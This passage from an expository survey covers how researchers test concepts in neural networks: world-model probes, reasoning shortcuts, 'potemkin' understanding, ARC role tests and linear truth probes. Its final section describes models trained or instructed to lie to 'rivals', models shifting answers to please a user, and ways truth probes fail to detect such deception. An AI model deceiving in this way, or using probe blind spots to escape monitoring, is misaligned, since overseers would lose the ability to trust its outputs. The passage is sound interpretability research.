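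In the network that used two past positions, a linear probe could read the force from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation it explained) of 0.999. The parameters of the orbit's ellipse were harder to read, with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network with the longer history forecast better and had apparently learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which preceded Newton's and says that planets follow ellipses.

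Liu and colleagues read the networks' activations but did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their result does not directly address the failed probe. They also kept the star's mass fixed, which made the force depend only on distance.

The inductive bias probe tests whether a network generalises according to the states the tester chose. Their result suggests that a network that fails may have no useful concept, or may have a different one that is adequate for its purpose. Ellipses are enough to forecast an undisturbed orbit, just as knowing the legal moves is enough to play Othello legally. An astronomer could use the ellipse network to predict next year's planetary positions, but could not rely on it to predict how a passing star would disturb the planets.

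Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated a force test with 25 labelled points per orbit and further training of the whole network. They scored the direction of the predicted force, with 1 for exactly right and 0 for a right angle to the true direction. An ordinary network averaged 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had also been trained to predict how its own activations would change, averaged 0.54. Without further training, it still scored higher than the ordinary network on more elongated orbits and with a star of twice the mass. But each average comes from a single original training run, and 0.54 is still low given that the force always points towards the star.

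Christou and colleagues also found that better forecasting does not always make forces easier to learn. Across five training runs, teaching the network to track angular momentum cut its average squared forecasting error from 0.86 to 0.14, but the score for force direction stayed at 0.29.

A network can fail after fine-tuning even when its concept is sound. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a network on seven tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating distances and angles between them. The network never received the cities' coordinates, but a recognisable world map formed in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on them.

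The network could use the new cities in other tasks after learning them from angles, but not after learning them from distances. In a further test with pairs of tasks, the new cities' positions were nearly ten times harder to read from the activations when the pair included distances. A network that had these invented cities in its original training placed them as accurately as the others, so their location did not cause the problem. The first network had a good map, but fine-tuning on distances did not add the new cities to it.

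### When the network also learns the rule

A trainable output layer can conceal a swap, but a worse problem can arise if the network learns its concepts and its rule together. Both can then be wrong in ways that cancel out, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut.

In their example, a network sees two digits and must determine whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. The network could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is not a possible answer. The same crude concepts would have been good enough if the network had used the correct rule, addition, since 0 + 1 is odd.

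Learning the rule greatly increases the number of possible errors. In a small version of this task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned. Any grouping of the digits that separates odd from even works, because the model can learn a rule that fits it.

Networks do learn these shortcuts. When the training data included all kinds of pairs, three of the five designs that learned their own rule had an F1 of at least 90 for the answers but no more than 9 for the digits. A network that received the correct rule scored 99 for the answers and 43 for the digits. In another experiment, the researchers left pairs whose first digit was even out of the training data, then tested one design on those pairs.

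| Extra help in training | F1 on familiar kinds of pair | F1 on even-then-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Correct rule taught | 99 | 1 |
| Digits labelled | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

Known remedies for shortcuts did little. Reading each digit separately had removed the shortcuts in the earlier addition experiments, but all of these networks read digits separately and still learned shortcuts. The researchers also tried making the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, encouraging it to use all the digits, and training it to give the same concepts for altered copies of an image. None of these improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination, although the last did reduce merging. Marconato and colleagues likewise warn that many remedies for shortcuts under a fixed rule do not carry over to networks that also learn the rule.

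Parity is a hard case because it allows shortcuts even with the correct rule. Ordinary addition does not allow joint shortcuts here, and most of the designs learned both the digits and the rule well.

### Making the test informative

The simplest control is to train a network of the same design on the new task from random weights. If it does just as well, the original network's success is no evidence that it already had the concept. In the Othello experiments, a transformer with no earlier training reached 96.7% accuracy at judging which colour had more discs along the edge, against 99.6% for one first trained on moves, so success on that task is little evidence of earlier learning. At judging which colour had more discs overall, the scores were 75.4% and 95.6%, so training on moves had clearly taught the network something useful for that task.

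A head start on a new task doesn't show that a network had already learned the concept being tested, because it can come from having learned everything else the task requires. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning* proves that, in its setting, a trained network needs fewer examples than an untrained one to learn a model that includes a feature new to both.

Using very little data makes it harder for a model to learn a concept during the test itself, but how small the dataset must be depends on the task. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Scores therefore depend partly on the size of the dataset. Testing several sizes, with an untrained network and an oracle at each, is fairer.

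Testers can also freeze the body of the network, meaning everything before the output layer. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used a version of this control on agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions. Some agents earned high rewards in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one type of agent, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, froze the prediction model, and had a standard planner choose actions using only that model. Agents with accurate predictions did as well as before. Rewards dropped sharply for the pole and pendulum agents that had learned from images, because the removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions.

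Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained classifiers to read positions and speeds from the frozen networks, and compared their errors with those of classifiers trained on shuffled answers. This guards against crediting the network with accuracy the classifier could have reached without it. But neither control would reveal that the car swaps pedestrians and red lights, because any newly trained output layer can undo the swap. To find that error, the tester has to keep the output rule fixed too, or compare the named outputs with a few labelled scenes.

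## Defining a concept, recognising it and producing it

A tester can change a language model's task by changing the prompt, without further training. The same model can define a haiku, decide whether a poem is one, write one, or complete one that lacks a line. Its weights are the same in every task, but it may use different internal states for different tasks.

Defining, recognising and producing a concept can each reveal errors that another would miss. For example, a model might count a poem as a haiku only if it has lines of five, seven and five syllables and is also about nature. Every haiku it writes will be correct, but it will wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem about a train. A model that counts every three-line poem as a haiku will accept poems that aren't haiku, and will probably write some too.

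Let V be the set of examples that the model counts as valid, and V* the correct set. If V is a proper subset of V*, production can't expose the error, because every example the model writes will be correct. Classification can expose it if the tester includes a valid example that V leaves out. Editing also starts from an example that the tester chose, so the model can't just use the easiest case it knows. A definition covers all of V at once, but the model may have learned the wording from its training data.

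*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) similarly defines a model as consistent between roles if it produces answers from the same set of responses that it accepts when checking answers. That set need not be the correct one.

### Keystones and potemkins

The argument that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and structured also has a mathematical form, which Mancoridis and colleagues set out. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions as well as possible examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

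if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose everyone holds one of three ideas of what a haiku is: lines of five, seven and five syllables, lines of five, eight and five, or any three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only someone with the right rule will reject it. A model that accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables would also reject it, since it has 18, and so pass the test. But the model would wrongly accept a poem with lines of six, six and five.

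Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Each string that such a model gets wrong, like the 6-6-5 poem, is a potemkin. Exams are valid for models if F_l = F_h. This equality doesn't hold in the haiku example because the 17-syllable rule is in F_l but not in F_h.

The framework represents each model as a single function that judges each string in only one way. The paper's best-known example conflicts with this assumption. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by ending the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme, whereas a person with a mistaken rule would have approved the poem.

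### Correct definitions, wrong examples

To find out how common such gaps were, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Using only the concepts that each model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, generate new ones under extra conditions, and edit existing ones.

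The potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing, but these numbers are on different scales. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would give a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so about 40% of the generated and edited examples failed.

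The difficulty of each role depended heavily on the subject. The table shows the share of wrong answers as a simple average across the seven models, without doubling.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Generating examples was the hardest task in game theory and the easiest for biases. If the models could state concepts but not apply them, we might expect the same task to be hardest in every domain. The tasks themselves probably explain much of the difference. A game theory example might need a table of payoffs in which every number is different and one player's best strategy has a specified probability, which takes a lot of arithmetic. For biases, a model could invent a clear case when generating an example, but when classifying it had to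 judge real posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", where the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists.

The study also has no human baseline. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and published examples in support, but did not test anyone. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. (The post also halves all three potemkin rates to undo the doubling, which is correct only for the classification rate.) Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the problem with definitions by requiring several correct classifications as well before they credited a model with a concept. This stricter requirement only modestly improved their predictions of which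 models would answer ten further questions correctly.

The objection weakens the claim that models fail in ways no human could. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a correct definition poorly predicted whether the model's other answers would be correct, even if people have the same weakness.

### Models that check their own examples

A model with a wrong but stable concept should still classify its own examples consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models generate five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, then classify them in separate queries. The disagreement rate, doubled so that guessing scores 1, averaged 0.22. It ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, whose classifications contradicted its earlier labels about a third of the time.

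They also built an automated test in which a model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that, so that a model can't do well by approving everything. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer as incorrect.

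The average rate on this test, again doubled, was 0.62, so about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers, which the test does not count. However, it is a lower bound on mistakes rather than misunderstandings, since calculation slips count too. o3-mini, which almost never disagreed with its own examples, scored 0.66 here, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. The LessWrong post raises the question of why. One possible reason is that finding a subtle planted error is harder than recognising a plain example.

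A model can define, recognise and produce a concept consistently and still have the concept wrong. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haiku that way and also accept them as correct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts, a model produced something with a required property and then judged whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had to give an invalid one. GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent on several tests of this kind, despite its poor result the year before, so the outcome depends a lot on the concepts and the wording.

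Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's consistency with how many medical mistakes it repeated from a list confirmed by doctors. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. The comparison involves only ten models, and a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes with that concept. The link also weakened substantially without one test, in which models judged their own answers that were correct but supported by incomplete reasoning. A general tendency to approve things could produce both high consistency and tolerance of incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from this tendency.

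### Rules written as programs

Judging whether a line of poetry contains a paradox takes an expert, and experts can disagree. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, avoided this problem by moving the role tests to ARC grid puzzles, where the concept is the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. For each of 400 public puzzles, they used one program to generate new pairs of grids and another to apply the correct rule to any grid. The model saw the puzzle's examples and, in separate conversations, had to:

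- define the rule by writing a Python program that carries it out;
- classify five pairs of grids as following the rule or not, with no mistakes;
- generate a new pair that follows the rule;
- edit a corrupted pair so that it follows the rule;
- invert the rule by finding an input that would produce a given output.

They tested five models on these puzzles and on 50 new ones they wrote. The table compares the usual ARC score, for drawing the right output grid, with the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five roles.

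| Model | Public puzzles, output grid | Public puzzles, all five roles | New puzzles, output grid | New puzzles, all five roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring success on all five tests at once. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. Depending on the role, GPT-5.4 passed between 74% and 85% of the public puzzles. If the results were independent, it would have passed all five roles on 34% of the puzzles. The actual figure was higher because some puzzles were easy in every role and others were hard in every role.

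Beger and colleagues checked whether testing a model in different roles reveals more failures than repeating the same role. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Testing each of the five roles once found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single role five times did so in 20.2%. Without the generation role, the two figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Changing roles therefore helped, but repetition would probably have found most of the same failures.

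Beger and colleagues could test this more precisely by running the program a model had written and comparing the result with the model's other answers. They considered only programs that solved the puzzle's examples and its original test grid. On the public puzzles, the model's answers in other roles agreed with its program 99.1% of the time when they were right, but only 21.1% of the time when they were wrong. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down.

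The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because a right answer should agree with a correct program and a wrong one should not. It is more informative to look at how often the models gave wrong answers despite having a correct program. From the published counts, this happened about 7% of the time for classifying, 16% for generating and 10% for inverting. The overall rate was 9% on the public puzzles and 24% on the new ones. These contradictions are real, but on the public puzzles, a model with a correct program usually applied the rule correctly in the other tasks.

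When a wrong answer did agree with the program, the program had passed the puzzle's own examples but contained the same error as the answer. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Pro inverted a rule incorrectly, its answer fitted its own program 73% of the time. It seems to have been using a slightly wrong rule consistently, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

The choice of negative examples matters, as it did with the celery in the pigeon experiments. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 rejected every wrong pair that came from a damaged version of the correct program, but accepted 47% of those containing mistakes made or designed by people. The other models accepted 60% to 71% of the pairs with human mistakes. When asked to generate or invert, models could also choose easy cases, and often produced the simplest valid example.

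The scores probably understate what these models can do, since Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings. But some of the models had probably seen the public puzzles in training. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra are stronger. The scores on the new puzzles have no proper human comparison, because the researchers did not measure how often people can pass all five roles. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague who had not written it could draw the right output.

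### No concept, several competences, or slips

Mancoridis and colleagues interpret failures like the ABAB poem as a sign that the model only appeared to understand. On this reading, the model can recite a correct definition without understanding it. It should then do well with concepts whose definitions are common in its training data and badly with new ones, and its mistakes should persist even on the simplest examples. A tester could invent a poetic form, show the model a few poems that follow it, and ask the model to define the form and write another. The new ARC puzzles are a test of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct program for 25% of them, and it can't have memorised those rules. Recitation may still explain some failures with literary terms, but not how a model writes a correct program for a new rule and then breaks that rule.

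Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a model may have several partly separate competences. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change each day and work from notes left by earlier jurors, with nobody in charge. People who can explain how to do something can usually do it, because both abilities draw on the same understanding. In a language model, different mechanisms may support the two abilities. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92 and another worked out that it ended in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described a different but also sound method, adding the ones and carrying, as taught in school.

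*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) had already proposed that explanation and execution follow separate, uncoordinated pathways, and treated this as a basic limitation of language models. Queloz and Beckmann see it as a different kind of understanding, not a lack of understanding, and hold that the pathways can cooperate. The abilities may also develop at different times. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, in experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at checking a fact than producing it, but only within a certain range of exposure to that fact in training.

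If defining, recognising and producing a concept are separate abilities, a model's errors should depend on which of the three the task requires. A model that can define slant rhyme but not write it should fail on most attempts to do so, and practice at classifying slant rhymes should do little to help it write them.

The remaining possibility is that the model has a sound concept but makes mistakes in applying it, which is the gap between competence and performance. Such mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next, and become more common as the task gets longer and less common when the model has more time to think. Some of the PotARCin results fit this well. GPT-5.4 passed all five roles on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 of them in both runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five on 38% of puzzles when it could reason first and on 22% when it could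 not.

The effect of reasoning is ambiguous, however. Without it, Claude also succeeded at writing the program less often (48% of the time, down from 67%), so it was less likely to find the rule. Reasoning also lets a model write out the rule before following it, which would help if defining a concept and using it were separate abilities.

A better test would separate these two benefits. After a model has written a correct program, the tester could ask it to classify grids with and without that program in the prompt. If seeing the program removes most of the errors, the model had the rule but was not using it to classify. If the errors remain on larger grids but disappear on very small ones, the model has trouble carrying out the rule. Errors that remain even on small grids with the program in the prompt would support the idea that the model can write the rule but not use it. Repeating each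 question several times would show whether the errors are stable or random.

Questions alone may still not show why the ABAB poem went wrong. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the model could have lacked a mechanism for producing rhymes, failed to activate it or applied it badly, or another mechanism could have overridden it. Examining the model's internals can sometimes distinguish these causes. Queloz and Beckmann describe a network that predicted the turns of Manhattan taxis and often failed on detours, apparently because it had no accurate map. A later study recovered an accurate map from the network's activations and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's own position. In another case, language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly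 100%.

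## Reading the same concept inside the model across tasks: the case of truth

A tester with access to a model's activations can find a pattern that marks a concept in one task and check whether the same pattern marks it in another. This doesn't require giving the model a new role. Much of this research is on truth, partly because a reliable truth probe could reveal when a chatbot says something that its activations mark as false. Researchers have built similar probes for harmfulness.

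### Fitting a direction and moving it

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical method. They give a language model short statements, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France." At each layer they record the activations at the final full stop, which for Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. They subtract the average of the training records, then fit a list of weights w so that

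P(true) = σ(w · h),

where h is the record for one statement and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a statement by how far its record lies along that direction. A simpler probe skips the fitting and takes w to be the average record for true statements minus the average for false ones.

To test the concept elsewhere, the tester keeps w unchanged and applies it to a new task, such as statements about arithmetic. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, the direction no longer separates true statements from false ones in that task. If the AUROC is near 0, the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. Reversing its sign would make it nearly perfect, so the direction tracks a real pattern, but that pattern has the opposite relation to truth in the new task.

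### The first claims of a general direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that large models have a general truth direction. They trained probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and applied them to statements about what Spanish words mean. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters), the probes were over 95% accurate. They also considered whether such probes merely detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so the activations contained information beyond how likely the text was.

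The number comparisons also show how narrow training can teach a probe the wrong concept. If every training statement has the form "x is larger than y", a probe can score well by checking whether the bigger number comes first. For "x is smaller than y", that check gives the wrong answer every time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording had an accuracy of 0.00 after this switch. The published probes scored 0.07 with the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55, about chance, with the larger one. Training on both kinds of comparison removes the ambiguity, and the result of over 95% came from probes trained that way.

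Negation causes a similar problem. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traces it to two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but with the two sides swapped for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, and adding negated statements to the training data separates them. The paper's summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

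The result of such a test also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and found them almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, then recovered in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Someone who tested only layer 7 would conclude that the model had no general truth direction, while testing only layer 20 might hide the problem with negation.

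### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A harder problem arises when all of a truth probe's training examples come from situations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the answer the context calls for, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe tracks.

Suppose a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Let T be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let P be the answer the context calls for, coded in the same way. Suppose the probe's score is

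s = aT + bP + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With allies P = T, so the score is (a + b)T plus noise, and only the sum of the weights matters. With rivals P = −T, so the score becomes (a − b)T plus noise. The invented weights below all add up to 2.

| Weight on truth, a | Weight on expected answer, b | AUROC for truth, allies | AUROC for truth, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
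| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.079 |
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

No test on allies can distinguish these five probes. The probe in the fourth row still gives some weight to truth, but with rivals it ranks the answers almost exactly backwards. The model's activations contain the true bit equally clearly in every row.

Jayabahu (2026) built the ally-and-rival game to study this complete agreement between two labels, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls "perfect aliasing." The prompt states the bit, for example as an access flag set to 1, and names two letters that stand for 0 and 1 in that round. Each round uses newly drawn letters, so a probe can't pass by reading which letter the model is about to produce. With allies, truth and the expected answer give identical training labels, so training a probe for either one produces exactly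 the same probe. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the expected answer.

Jayabahu trained some models to play the game by rewarding them for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and instructed others to deceive rivals. He compared probes trained only on cases with allies to probes trained on cases with both allies and rivals. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for truth in cases with rivals, at the model's final layer.

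| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
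| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that reward training had not taught Gemma to hide the truth or stop representing it, since the bit was perfectly readable from the same activations. The third column alone might suggest otherwise. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the probes trained on both had about 700 examples and the others had about 350.

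The last two models did not learn the game. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time. The probes' high scores on these models suggest that the probes respond to both truth and the answer the model is going to give, because a constant answer shifts every probe output by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Settling this would require a comparison using rounds where the model's answer differs from the expected one, which Jayabahu did not run.

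The probe's performance also depends on depth. In Gemma, the probe trained on allies ranked rival rounds correctly up to layer 16, but its performance had collapsed by about layer 27 of 42. The model's answer is probably a stronger signal near the output, and when two signals fit the labels equally well, training does not favor the weaker one.

A bit stated in the prompt is a weak test of whether the model represents truth, since the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work the bit out, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In an instructed Gemma model, probes trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance up to layer 16 and were perfect from layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, which is evidence against copying. But this model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time, and three attempts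 at reward training failed to produce a model that played this version properly.

### Refitting can create the difference it measures

Testers often train a new probe for each condition they want to compare, but differences between the probes can then look like changes in the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, under 14 system prompts that told it in different words how to treat rivals. Probes refitted on allies for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals. A single probe, trained on a fifteenth prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from refitting the probes. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new rounds with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080, as if the representation had reversed, while the frozen one scored 0.986.

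A frozen probe can fail even when the information is still present. One probe, trained on cases where the bit was stated and then frozen, scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, although a refitted probe reached 1.000. A tester who reports both scores can see whether the information is missing or just encoded differently.

The same ambiguity affects earlier work. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge factual statements truthfully or deceptively and trained separate probes for each instruction. They found that the probes predicted the model's "True" or "False" answer in all conditions, and concluded that the factual signal survives deception. But under the deceptive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to simple affirmative statements matched the facts only about 10% of the time. A probe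 that predicts those answers also predicts the facts with its sign reversed, so its accuracy can't show whether it tracks the answers or the facts.

### How far truth probes travel

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic than Marks and Tegmark. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, worked on each other's data, but most transfers failed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was mostly below 0.5. When they limited each probe to a few of the 3,584 activation values, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

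"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for the first result. Two random directions in a space that large would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. The concept also differs from the one in the city statements, because whether a model's own answer is correct depends on its ability as well as on the facts. A probe can predict success partly by recognising easy questions.

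Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the task harder. They trained one probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on the same kind of statement with five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Even when probes were tested on the task they were trained on, scores fell once the list had three cities, the point at which the model has to count rather than just check both cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But at layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities, and asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement raised this to 1.0. Truth directions therefore seem to transfer fairly easily between subjects but to fail when the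 model has to keep track of intermediate results. The models were small, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have truth directions ranging from one that works in every domain to others that work in only one. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second kind scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which means it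 tended to rate false statements as more truthful than true ones.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. After removing the general directions from the activations, they found other directions that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere.

A direction that works in every training domain need not correspond to a single concept. If truth about cities lies along one direction and truth about sums along another at right angles to it, the sum of the two directions separates true from false in both domains, but not in a third domain that uses a third direction. Azizian and colleagues found this pattern. Training on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes, while training on six and testing on the seventh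 gave much worse results than a probe trained on the seventh. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be such a mixture. Success on a domain left out of training is therefore better evidence of generality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported such success in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, with training data from more than 40 datasets.

Ying and colleagues can also predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) by comparing two probes' directions with a cosine adjusted for how activations vary in the new domain:

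w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the new data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. A probe that gives nearly the same scores as a successful one will also succeed, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Calculating it also requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it explains failures better than it forecasts them.

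### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a frozen probe fails on a new task, the probe may have learned something other than truth, the model may use separate concepts of truth in the two tasks, or the model may lack the answers to the new task. The first control is to train and test a fresh probe on the new task, which shows whether the model's activations contain the relevant information.

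| Explanation | Fresh probe on the new task | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the wrong thing | succeeds | Retrain the old probe on examples where truth and the suspected rival disagree, then transfer it again |
| The model has several truth-like concepts | succeeds | Train on many other tasks and hold this one out; erase one task's direction and see whether the others still work |
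| The model does not know the answer | fails | Ask the model directly; supply the intermediate results and probe again |

Negation fits the first explanation, because adding negated statements fixes the probe. The ally-and-rival game probably fits it too, although the examples that fixed the probe there came from the same situation where it had failed.

The counting failure is harder to classify. A fresh probe scored 0.82, so missing information doesn't explain the score of 0.57. But a list of two cities can be judged by checking each city, so the probe may have learned to detect whether both facts hold. Retraining it on lists of three cities would test that. For sums with three operations, a fresh probe scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. The model may lack the information, but a linear probe would also fail if the model stored the result in a more complicated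 form. Poulis and colleagues did not ask the model for answers, though wrong answers wouldn't have proved that the information was missing. In Jayabahu's game, a model that had to infer the bit answered only 73% of allies correctly, although a probe could read the bit perfectly with rivals.

Erasure experiments give some evidence that models have several concepts of truth. Ying and colleagues removed the information that identified one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The probes for other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to some domains and not others, depending on what the researchers had erased. The different kinds of truth seem to share some directions but not all.

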